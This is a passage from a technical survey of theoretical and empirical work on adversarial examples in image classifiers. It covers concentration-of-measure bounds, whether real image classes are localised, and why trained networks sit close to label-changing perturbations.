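The distances are short for normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces of growing dimension where α falls at a Gaussian rate. If typical distances in the space are of order d, an attack of size of order √d is enough. Distributions with independent coordinates are one example, when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. For random strings of d bits, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that raising an error rate of 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√d bit changes per string, and raising it to 99% takes about 2.34√d. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 changes, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

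In the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the "error" can be any unwanted event, and the random point can be a whole training set of m independent examples. If the probability that training has a bad outcome is not too small, an attacker can make that outcome almost certain by replacing roughly √m of the examples, even with correctly labeled ones. The attacker has to see the full training set first.

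Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the data. The generator turns a vector of k independent standard Gaussian numbers, called latent variables, into a picture. Smooth here means that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L. Any classifier of pictures also divides up the latent space, where the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies. If no class has more than half of the probability, a change of length η or less alters the label of a random picture with probability at least

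1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

This is 83% for η = 2L and 98.6% for η = 3L. Suppose L = 1 and the pictures are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, about √k. A change of 2L is then 20% of a picture's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The dimension that matters is therefore the number of latent variables, not the number of pixels.

For CIFAR-10, with a generator of 100 latent variables, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of the pictures have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of a typical picture's length. In the three networks tested, perturbations below 1% of that length were enough to change the labels of a quarter of the pictures.

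Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately, so a wide gap between the classes offers no escape. The class must satisfy Talagrand's transportation inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into another one. The limit is σ√(2D), where σ describes the spread of the class and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Now let the second distribution be the same class restricted to its error set. Its relative entropy is ln(1/μ), where μ is the error rate on that class, so the root-mean-square distance from the class to its error set is at most

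σ√(2 ln(1/μ))

For an error rate of one in a billion, the critical attack size is 6.4σ, close to the 6.0σ of the Gaussian case. Beyond this size, accuracy under attack falls at a Gaussian rate. The inequality holds for Gaussians, many other single-peaked distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and distributions obtained by applying smooth maps to these, so Dohmatob recovers versions of several of the other results.

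The paper also states a version for l-infinity limits in which the critical size shrinks by a further factor of √d. That version can't hold for every error set. If a classifier errs exactly when one coordinate exceeds a threshold, changing the other coordinates doesn't help the attacker, so the l-infinity distance to the error set equals the l2 distance.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a d-dimensional cube. They assume that the density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of the uniform distribution, and that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then the share of the class that the classifier labels correctly, and that no change of l2 length ε can push into another label, is at most

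U · (1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε))

The factor √(2π) comes from applying Φ to each coordinate, which turns Gaussian numbers into uniform ones. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points 2.5 apart in the Gaussian space end up at most 1 apart in the cube.

For a uniform density, U is 1. With ε = 1, the share of safe points is then at most 0.6%, so a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of points. Two random points in a cube of ImageNet's dimension are about 158 apart. (A simplified formula in the paper has 2π where the exponent should have π, and would give 99.97% instead of 99.4%.)

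When U = 1, many points are simply misclassified, because the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and at least half of its points lie in regions where the classifier gives another label. A perfect classifier is possible only if U is at least 2, for example when two classes each fill half of the cube. With U = 2, the theorem still puts 98.8% of points within distance 1 of the other label. Allowing larger changes keeps the bound meaningful at much higher densities, up to about U = 10¹³⁸ for ε = 10. Some high-dimensional distributions exceed even that, and real images may be among them.

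The same bound holds for l-infinity limits, but it is nearly useless there. An l-infinity limit of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, and at a limit of 8/255 the bound guarantees almost nothing beyond the points the network already misclassifies.

All of these theorems prove that a nearby failure exists, but not that an attacker can find it. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats existence and discovery as separate questions, since a model can have many nearby failures that a given attack doesn't reach efficiently. But for some of the distributions above, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find nearby failures in time polynomial in the dimension, provided that the initial error rate is at least one over some polynomial in the dimension.

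### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples depends on how they are defined. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions. In each, an attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′.

- **Changed prediction:** the classifier gives x′ a different label from x.
- **Entry into the error set:** the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x′.
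- **Corrupted instance:** the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x.

The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the true label doesn't change between x and x′. The second condition is reasonable for tiny changes to most photographs, but it can fail near the true border between two classes. In the example of two classes that each fill half of the cube, a perfect classifier changes its label exactly where the true label changes. A change from x to x′ that crosses this border counts as an adversarial example under the first and third definitions, but a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the second.

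| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Definition | Does it apply to a perfect classifier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Entry into the error set | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentration of measure | Entry into the error set | No |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | Corrupted instance | No |
| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Smooth generator with Gaussian latent variables | Changed prediction | Yes |
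| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U times uniform | Corrupted instance | Yes |

The theorems that apply to perfect classifiers are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. They show that most inputs lie a short distance from a change of label, but for a perfect classifier the new label is correct. They establish a real failure only if the true label stays the same over that distance.

The first definition can also miss failures. Suppose an input is a string of bits and its true label is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1. A classifier has learned to require those five and 95 others. For a random string, changing the classifier's answer takes about 50 bit changes on average, so the classifier looks robust by the first definition. But setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes the true answer "yes", while the classifier almost always answers "no". By the second definition, an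 attacker needs at most six changes.

### What a lower error rate buys

For data that meet the assumptions of the error-set theorems, the only way to move errors farther from typical inputs is to make them rarer. The distance grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ, where μ is the error rate. In the Gaussian case, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, roughly doubles the largest possible median distance. On the concentric spheres, doubling the distance allowed at an error rate of one in 10 million would require an error rate of about 1 in 10²⁵.

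Image classifiers are far from such low error rates. Ford and colleagues calculate that, for noise with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 1 in 10¹⁵ for the typical noisy copy of a picture to be at a distance of more than 5 from the nearest error. An ImageNet network that they trained on noise of this strength misclassified 40% of noisy test pictures.

They suggest testing with noise as a quick check on proposed defences. Several published defences for ImageNet had stopped gradient attacks only by making the gradients uninformative, and stronger attacks later broke them. None of these defences had reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts early. The check can be wrong. One network for handwritten digits resisted small l-infinity changes but classified only 78% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

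The theorems give only an upper limit on the distance from a typical input to the nearest error, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that errors are far away. Errors with the same total probability can lie much closer to typical inputs if they form many scattered specks instead of a single half-space or cap. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi illustrate this with a classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard, which is far easier to fool than one with a single flat boundary.

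The theorems that rely on an error set don't apply to a network with an error rate of exactly zero, but sampling can't establish that the rate is zero. Twenty million random test points without an error are equally consistent with the perfect squaring network and the one with 325 wrong coefficients.

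## Whether real images meet the assumptions of the inevitability theorems

The theorems proving that nearby errors are inevitable assume that the data are spread out in some way, for example over most of a cube or like the output of a smooth generator, but real images may not be. If each class fills only a tiny part of the space and wide gaps separate the classes, a classifier can put its boundaries in the gaps.

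### Two conditions for a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what a robust classifier requires of the data. They start by defining a localised class (their own word is "concentrated"). A class is localised at rate ε if some region holds at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most

C · exp(−εd)

for some constant C. Their first theorem is about a classifier that, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, still gives the right label after any change of l2 length up to ε. Such a classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised at rate ε. C is then the volume of the region where the classifier gives that class's label.

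An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label. In their proof, Pal and colleagues scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a set's volume grows as the set expands, then implies that safe inputs make up at most (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

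The theorem also assumes that no permitted change takes an input outside the ball. The data must then lie within 1 − ε of the centre, so they occupy at most (1 − ε)^d of the ball, regardless of the classifier. Without this assumption, a robust classifier can exist even when the classes are large. Suppose one class fills the part of a unit cube where the first coordinate is below 0.4, and another fills the part where it is above 0.6. Each class fills 40% of the cube in any dimension, and no change shorter than 0.1 can move an input from either class across a flat boundary halfway between them.

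For longer attacks, localisation really is necessary. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that if half of a class is to be safe from changes of length 5, its peak density must be at least 10³⁵ times that of the uniform distribution. (This applies to any class whose label covers at most half of the cube.)

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition for a robust classifier to exist. Each class needs a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Under this condition, Pal and colleagues construct a classifier that can be fooled by changes of length ε on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs. The classifier gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, except where this would overlap with another class. The proof uses only the separation between the regions,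 not their volume.

In one of their examples, the data lie on a sphere of radius 1. Points in the first class lie in a cap around a pole, with their angle from the pole uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. In 100 dimensions, the cap covers less than 1 part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the surface. If the classifier's boundary follows the edge of the cap, an attack that moves inputs by up to 0.01 radians can push only a tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second, which lies mostly near the equator. If the classes are equally common, about 5% of inputs are open to attack. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee here, because the first class's density is unbounded at the pole.

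These theorems show that a robust classifier exists, but not how to train one. Pal and colleagues construct one for data near a few low-dimensional flat subspaces. It classified about 97% of handwritten digits correctly and could certify robustness to some changes that randomized smoothing could not.

There is some evidence that real image classes are separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in four image collections, pictures from different classes were much farther apart than the usual attack sizes. This result covers only the pictures in those collections, and a larger sample could include ambiguous ones that lie between two classes.

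### Measuring concentration from samples

The 2018 theorems that start from an error set assume concentration of measure, which researchers can test on real data. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for an error set that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the attack distance. If a set contains 5% of the images, and only 18% of all images are in it or within the attack distance of it, concentration of measure can't force a classifier with a 5% error rate to have more than 18% error under attack.

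"Empirically Measuring Concentration" restricts the search to simple shapes because nobody can search every possible error set. For l-infinity attacks, it groups the most densely packed images into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. For l2 attacks, it uses unions of balls. It proves that the best set of each kind approaches the true optimum as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together, though its search procedure may not find the best set. It then measures each set it finds on separate test images.

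*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, choosing directions in which the images vary a lot. On artificial Gaussian data, where the right answer was 84.13%, this method gave 84.18%. The box method found no set that left any point out of reach.

In the table below, "lowest error found" is the share of images in or near the best error set. Without attack, the trained networks had roughly the same error as the error sets in the same rows.

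| Images and attack limit | Search | Error without attack | Lowest error found under attack | Trained network under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, l-infinity 0.3 | Boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits, l-infinity 0.3 | Half-spaces | 1.25% | 1.75% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits, l2 1.5 | Balls | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Boxes | 14.2% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
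| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Half-spaces | 5.2% | 6.3% | no match |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Boxes, ambiguous images only | 8% | 18% | 34% |

A better search reduced the lowest error for handwritten digits to 1.75% (second row), so the networks are not as close to the limit set by the data as the first row suggested. On CIFAR-10, the half-space result means the data permit a classifier with 5% error to resist attack on more than 93% of images.

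The last row comes from Zhang and Evans (2021), *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. They point out that the earlier searches ignore labels and may choose errors that no trained classifier would make. For two Gaussian clusters, for example, the best error set lies on the far side of one cluster, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers tend to fail on pictures that people also find ambiguous. So Zhang and Evans scored each CIFAR-10 test picture by how much human labellers disagreed about it, and required the error set's average score to be as high as that of leading networks' errors.

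With this restriction, the highest robustness found for a classifier with 8% error was about 82%, compared with 90% without it and 66% for the best trained network. The true limit may be above 82%, because the search used boxes, which had given looser estimates than half-spaces. Ambiguous pictures thus explain at most about a third of the gap between 90% and 66%.

### Image classes at rising resolution

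These experiments used tiny pictures at a single resolution, so they couldn't show what happens as dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three collections of large images and shrank each to several sizes, which changes the dimension but not the subject. The collections were 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images classified by which of ten generators made them.

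They first estimated the volume of each class. They found the principal components of its images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and drew the smallest box aligned with these directions that contained every image in the class. They then wrote its volume as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means stronger localisation.

| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
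| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Seeds, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| AI-generated, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| AI-generated, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

Even if λ were constant, the volume would fall exponentially with d. Because λ rises with d, the volume falls even faster. For seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrinks from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

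This makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound useless for these images. The bound depends on the peak density U, and a class that fits in a box of volume exp(−λd) must have a peak density of at least exp(λd). The share of safe points is at most about U · exp(−πε²), which falls below 1 only when ε exceeds roughly

√(λd/π)

For seeds at 96 by 96, d is 27,648 and λ is 2.91, so the theorem guarantees only that an attack exists within a length of 160. The cube of possible images has a diameter of 166, and a change of length 83 is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Even at 32 by 32, the guaranteed length is 28, which is also enough to turn any picture grey.

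### How far to trust the boxes

The volume estimates have serious weaknesses. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless the class has more than d images, and each seed class had only 300 images in 27,648 dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered versions of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. As a result, the width of the box along most directions reflects these alterations more than natural differences between seeds. The researchers describe the altered images as a numerical device and not as a faithful sample of the class.

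Part of the rise in λ is also a sampling effect. With 30,000 samples in 27,648 dimensions, some directions will show almost no variation by chance, and principal components pick out those directions. For Gaussian noise with equal spread in every direction, this would raise λ by about 0.39 at 96 by 96 but 0.03 at 32 by 32. That accounts for about a sixth of the rise for seeds. The true effect could be larger, because the 30,000 samples are altered copies of 300 pictures and contain less information than 30,000 independent pictures.

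The box also does not show that the classes are separated. Neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are usually similar, so most of the dimensions added at higher resolution describe fine detail that varies little. This shrinks the box for any set of photographs, and λ rises almost as fast for all the classes together as it does for single classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test real images for strong localisation, which includes separation.

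The bound is still too weak to guarantee attacks as small as those observed. The largest mean square error any of their networks required was 0.000667. For the theorem to guarantee an attack of that size at 96 by 96, λ would have to be below about 0.002, over a thousand times smaller than the estimate. The typical side of the box would then be about 0.998, compared with 0.05 for seeds.

### Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier

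Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks. They had trained one for each combination of four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, four resolutions and the three collections. The attack followed the gradient until the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean square error that was enough to change its label on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

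This error fell as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. For the most robust network at each size, it fell most on the AI-generated images, by a factor of more than 20. In some cases, training mattered more than resolution. On the food images, a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images needed about four times as much error at 400 by 400 as an undefended one did at 64 by 64.

Whether "easier" is the right word depends on how the attack is measured. Because mean square error is an average over all d values, it can fall while the total length grows. This happened with the undefended CLIP model on seeds (CLIP is a pretrained image encoder, here with a small classifier on top):

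| Resolution | d | Mean square error, in millionths | Total l2 length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.74 | 0.15 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The error per pixel value fell tenfold, but the total length doubled. By the same conversion, length grew between the lowest and highest resolutions in 40 of the 48 combinations of collection, architecture and defence, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. All seven were MobileNet or ResNet-50 networks that identified image generators, a task that probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail.

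Mean square error is the more useful measure for an attacker who wants to edit a picture without anyone noticing, because people usually view a picture at a similar size whatever its resolution. By that measure, attacks became easier at higher resolution. The total l2 length of the change is the right measure for a certificate that no attack within a fixed l2 radius can succeed. In most of these experiments, successful attacks needed a larger total change at higher resolution, but a fixed radius also covers a smaller amount of visible distortion there.

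The CLIP model also resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before processing it, so the network's input dimension stayed fixed while the number of values the attacker controlled changed. The tenfold fall could come from the attacker's freedom to make finer changes, but not from a larger input to the network.

### Choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a fraction V of the cube, the extra perturbation length needed to reach a chosen label, rather than just any wrong one, is about √(ln(1/V)/π). This is 1.2 for V = 1%, whatever the dimension d. If the permitted mean square error stays fixed, the total permitted length grows as √d, so the extra length becomes negligible by comparison as d increases.

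Targeted attacks did need only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones. For the most robust networks, the mean square error was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, averaged over target labels, which makes the perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest label, the error was 3 to 6.5 times as large. The ratio was lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest for seeds and food, but not for AI-generated images. These results partly match the theorem's prediction but don't support its explanation, because the theorem requires the same limit on peak density that these images exceed.

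### What is left of the link with dimension

On small images, concentration of measure permits far more robustness than trained networks achieve, and on larger images the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee. The smooth-generator theorem of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi applies to generated versions of CIFAR-10, but actual attacks there were over ten times shorter than the length within which the theorem guarantees that one exists. These theorems therefore don't explain why image classifiers are so fragile.

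Fragility per pixel still rises with resolution, but higher dimension alone need not cause it. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of digits by copying each pixel into a block of b by b identical pixels. A classifier that first averages each block is exactly as accurate as the original, and the perturbation needed to fool it is b times as long but has the same mean square error. Real high-resolution photographs also contain new detail, which a network can learn to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the rise in fragility comes from geometry, the images or the networks.

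## Why trained networks have nearby errors even when the data allow robustness

If the images allow a robust classifier, the fragility must come from the network or its training. One line of research studies networks before training, when their weights are still random.

### Networks with random weights

For a single linear unit with d random weights, the cosine between the weight vector and a fixed input is typically about 1/√d, so moving the input along the weight vector by about 1/√d of the input's length flips the sign of the output. For a 32 by 32 colour picture (d = 3,072), that is about 1.8% of the input's length.

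Deep random networks behave in much the same way. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same weights at every position of the input. For an input x with no coordinate larger than 1, their proof establishes three facts that hold with high probability:

- The size of the output at x is at most some constant a.
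- The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. This distance doesn't depend on d, while the length of a typical input grows as √d, so the ratio of the two is of order 1/√d. The full theorem shows that a single gradient step flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%.

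The third fact holds because each coordinate of the gradient is tiny in a large random network, and no layer stretches any vector by more than a constant factor. The stretching bound is harder to prove for convolutional layers, because repeating the same weights leaves much less independent randomness. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition to split each layer into small blocks, one per frequency, and bound each block separately. They assume a fixed number of layers, a number of channels (values per position) that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero.

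*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already given a simpler proof that such changes exist, though not a way to find them. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights for the first layer, so a proof for randomly rotated inputs also covers a fixed input. If every activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), the network's output is positive for half of the rotated inputs and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to both halves.

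The distance in this theorem depends on the number of channels per position rather than the total number of input values, so the theorem is useless for a raw colour picture, which has only three channels. In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, every input counts as a channel, and the theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, a sign change within 20% of the input's length. That is about 11 times the typical distance for a single linear unit. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth. Earlier papers from 2020 to 2023 proved similar results for fully connected networks, with fewer and fewer restrictions on the layer widths.

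None of these theorems covers trained networks. A random network's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, so flipping one is not an error. The margin depends on the size of the output relative to the length of the gradient, and training changes both. Training can produce a wide margin by increasing the output on real pictures, unless the gradient grows just as fast.

### Data on a thin surface

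Training can also leave part of the random initial network unchanged. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a smooth surface of dimension k in a space of dimension d. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. Training examples specify the correct output only on the surface. But to resist every change of length up to ε, the network must be correct throughout a d-dimensional tube of radius ε around it.

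They tested this by placing two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3 with 1,000 training points on each, in spaces of increasing dimension. The extra coordinates were always zero, so the circles and the gap between them stayed the same, but ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension grew.

The way gradients work may explain these errors. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. If that value is zero in every training example, the weight keeps its random starting value, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. An attacker can then change the unused coordinates to exploit these untrained weights. In real photographs every pixel varies, so training changes every first-layer weight at least slightly, but it has less influence on directions in which the pictures hardly vary.

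Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of the adversarial perturbations. With codimension 1, 88% were within 10 degrees of the perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. With codimension 500, 93% were, but so are more than 99.9% of random directions, since almost every direction leads off the circle. The angles are therefore good evidence for their account only at low codimension, and the steady loss of robustness is stronger evidence.

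Training on attacked pictures doesn't easily fill the tube. In high codimension, most of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, and a ball of radius ε around a training point reaches only the part of the edge almost directly above that point. For n training points on a flat two-dimensional surface of area A, the balls cover at most a fraction

2πnε²/(dA)

of the tube. In a second experiment, the classes were two parallel squares with sides of length 20, a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points in total. Every point of the squares was within 1 of a training point. With ε = 1 and d = 502, the balls still cover at most 0.7% of the tube.

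In this experiment, networks trained on attacks of length up to 1 remained vulnerable to shorter attacks, and the attacks needed became shorter as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, but the networks were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training points, which gives each input the label of the closest one. Changing an unused coordinate adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it never affects which point is closest. The paper's theory guarantees that this classifier resists all changes shorter than 0.75 on these squares, whatever the codimension. High codimension therefore gives an attacker many directions to try, but whether they work depends on the classifier.

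### The size of a network's perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different explanation, based on a network's perceptual manifold for each class. This is the set of all possible pictures that the network assigns to the class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. They argue that if this set extends in almost every direction, it will pass close to any picture, including pictures of other classes.

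To sample the set, they start from a picture of pure noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They repeatedly move the picture along the gradient that raises the class probability, clip the values to the valid range, and stop as soon as the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

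Here the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal components. The ratio is d if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one.

| Network | d | Participation ratio of its samples | Participation ratio of natural images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
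| CLIP with 32 × 32 pictures of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP with 224 × 224 pictures of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method estimates intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies, by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimate is about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images, at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust networks.

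Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 had lower participation ratios, and their samples lay farther from the noise where the search began. Most samples looked like noise to a person. Recognisable animals appeared only for the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest ratios. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the deer samples had a participation ratio of 80, and some looked like deer.

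### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a k-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the cube of possible pictures. They estimate the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid as

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the difference between two random pictures has a variance of 1/6. The first term adds up the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Along the other k directions the picture lies about √(k/6) from the centre, and the second term is the squared distance left after subtracting the radius.

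With d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the simulated squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula gives 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, ignoring its short axes.) A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the 8/255 limit allows a change of length at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically too far away to explain the attacks.

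High dimension also doesn't guarantee that the set is close to real pictures. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and its confidence rises steeply on either side. A search from noise reaches either label after a tiny change, so the samples have a participation ratio near 3,060. But if all real pictures have averages below 0.4 or above 0.6, no l-infinity change smaller than 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, can alter their labels.

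### What the dimension measure inherits from the noise

The sampling method raises a further problem. If the network becomes confident after a very small change, the search stops while the picture is still almost entirely noise, and the samples keep the noise's dimension. Untouched uniform noise has a true participation ratio of d. An estimate from N samples is lower, at about

d/(1 + d/N)

For a million samples, this is 3,063 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the value reported for the standard network. For the larger images, it is about 131,000, within a few per cent of the values for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The variances along the principal components also fit this explanation. For standard networks, they cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 0.083 in every direction.

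The participation ratio therefore partly measures how far the search moved. If every search adds a change of length 1, and these changes vary evenly over only ten directions, the true ratio falls from 3,072 to about 3,058. If the changes have length 5, it falls to about 900. For the most robust networks, the squared length of the change was about 600, which is more than the average squared distance of 512 between two random pictures and large enough that the change can overwrite most of the noise.

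The method thus accounts for part of the link between low dimension and long distance, but not all of it, because long changes in many unrelated directions would keep the ratio high. The value of 250 shows that samples from robust networks share a limited set of patterns, while the value of 3,060 mainly reflects that standard networks become confident very close to noise.

Salvatore and colleagues made several checks, but none of them removes this problem:

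- **Starting from natural images:** they repeated the distance measurement for the truck class from pictures of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter and agreed closely with those from noise across networks. This supports the use of noise to measure distance, but it doesn't test the dimension estimate.
- **Sample size:** on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off near a million samples. The nearest-neighbour estimate kept rising, although the order of the networks stayed the same.
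- **A meaningless prompt:** for CLIP, a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as real descriptions. This is what one would expect if the dimension came from the noise.
- **Larger pictures:** more robust ImageNet networks also had lower participation ratios, but the method was the same.

A better test would continue each search as a random walk inside the perceptual manifold until the picture no longer depended on its starting noise, and then measure the dimension.

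An earlier method avoids the noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training picture of another class and allowed changes only within a random m-dimensional subspace. They increased m until gradient search could usually reach a 50% probability for the target class, and took 3,072 − m as the class's dimension. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had a dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough. This confirms that the classes can be reached from real pictures in many ways, but not that they are close, because the method doesn't limit the length of the change.

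The trend with robustness was also the opposite. Networks that were more robust to Gaussian noise and to corruptions such as blur had higher-dimensional classes, and so did networks trained on more data. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These comparisons concern ordinary corruptions, not adversarial attacks, so they don't directly contradict the later study, but they show that a lower dimension is not a general sign of robustness. Neither study changed the dimension itself to test the effect on robustness.

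### How many parameters robustness needs

Robustness may also require larger networks than accuracy does. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for networks that fit their training data smoothly. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, summarise it, a network with p parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions must have a steepest slope L of at least about

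√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the slope bounded therefore takes about n times d parameters, although about n can be enough to fit the examples.

The law follows from concentration of measure. The argument assumes that the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1 and that the labels contain some random noise that the network has to fit. If the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, the output of a function with slope at most L varies by only about L/√d across most inputs. Leaving out constants, the chance that a fixed function of this kind fits one random label is about exp(−d/L²), and the chance that it fits n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions. For one of them to fit all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

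With p = n, the slope must reach at least √d somewhere. The output can then change by 1 when the input moves by 1/√d of its length, the same fraction as in the random networks. The law bounds only the steepest slope, so it doesn't show that typical inputs have errors this close.

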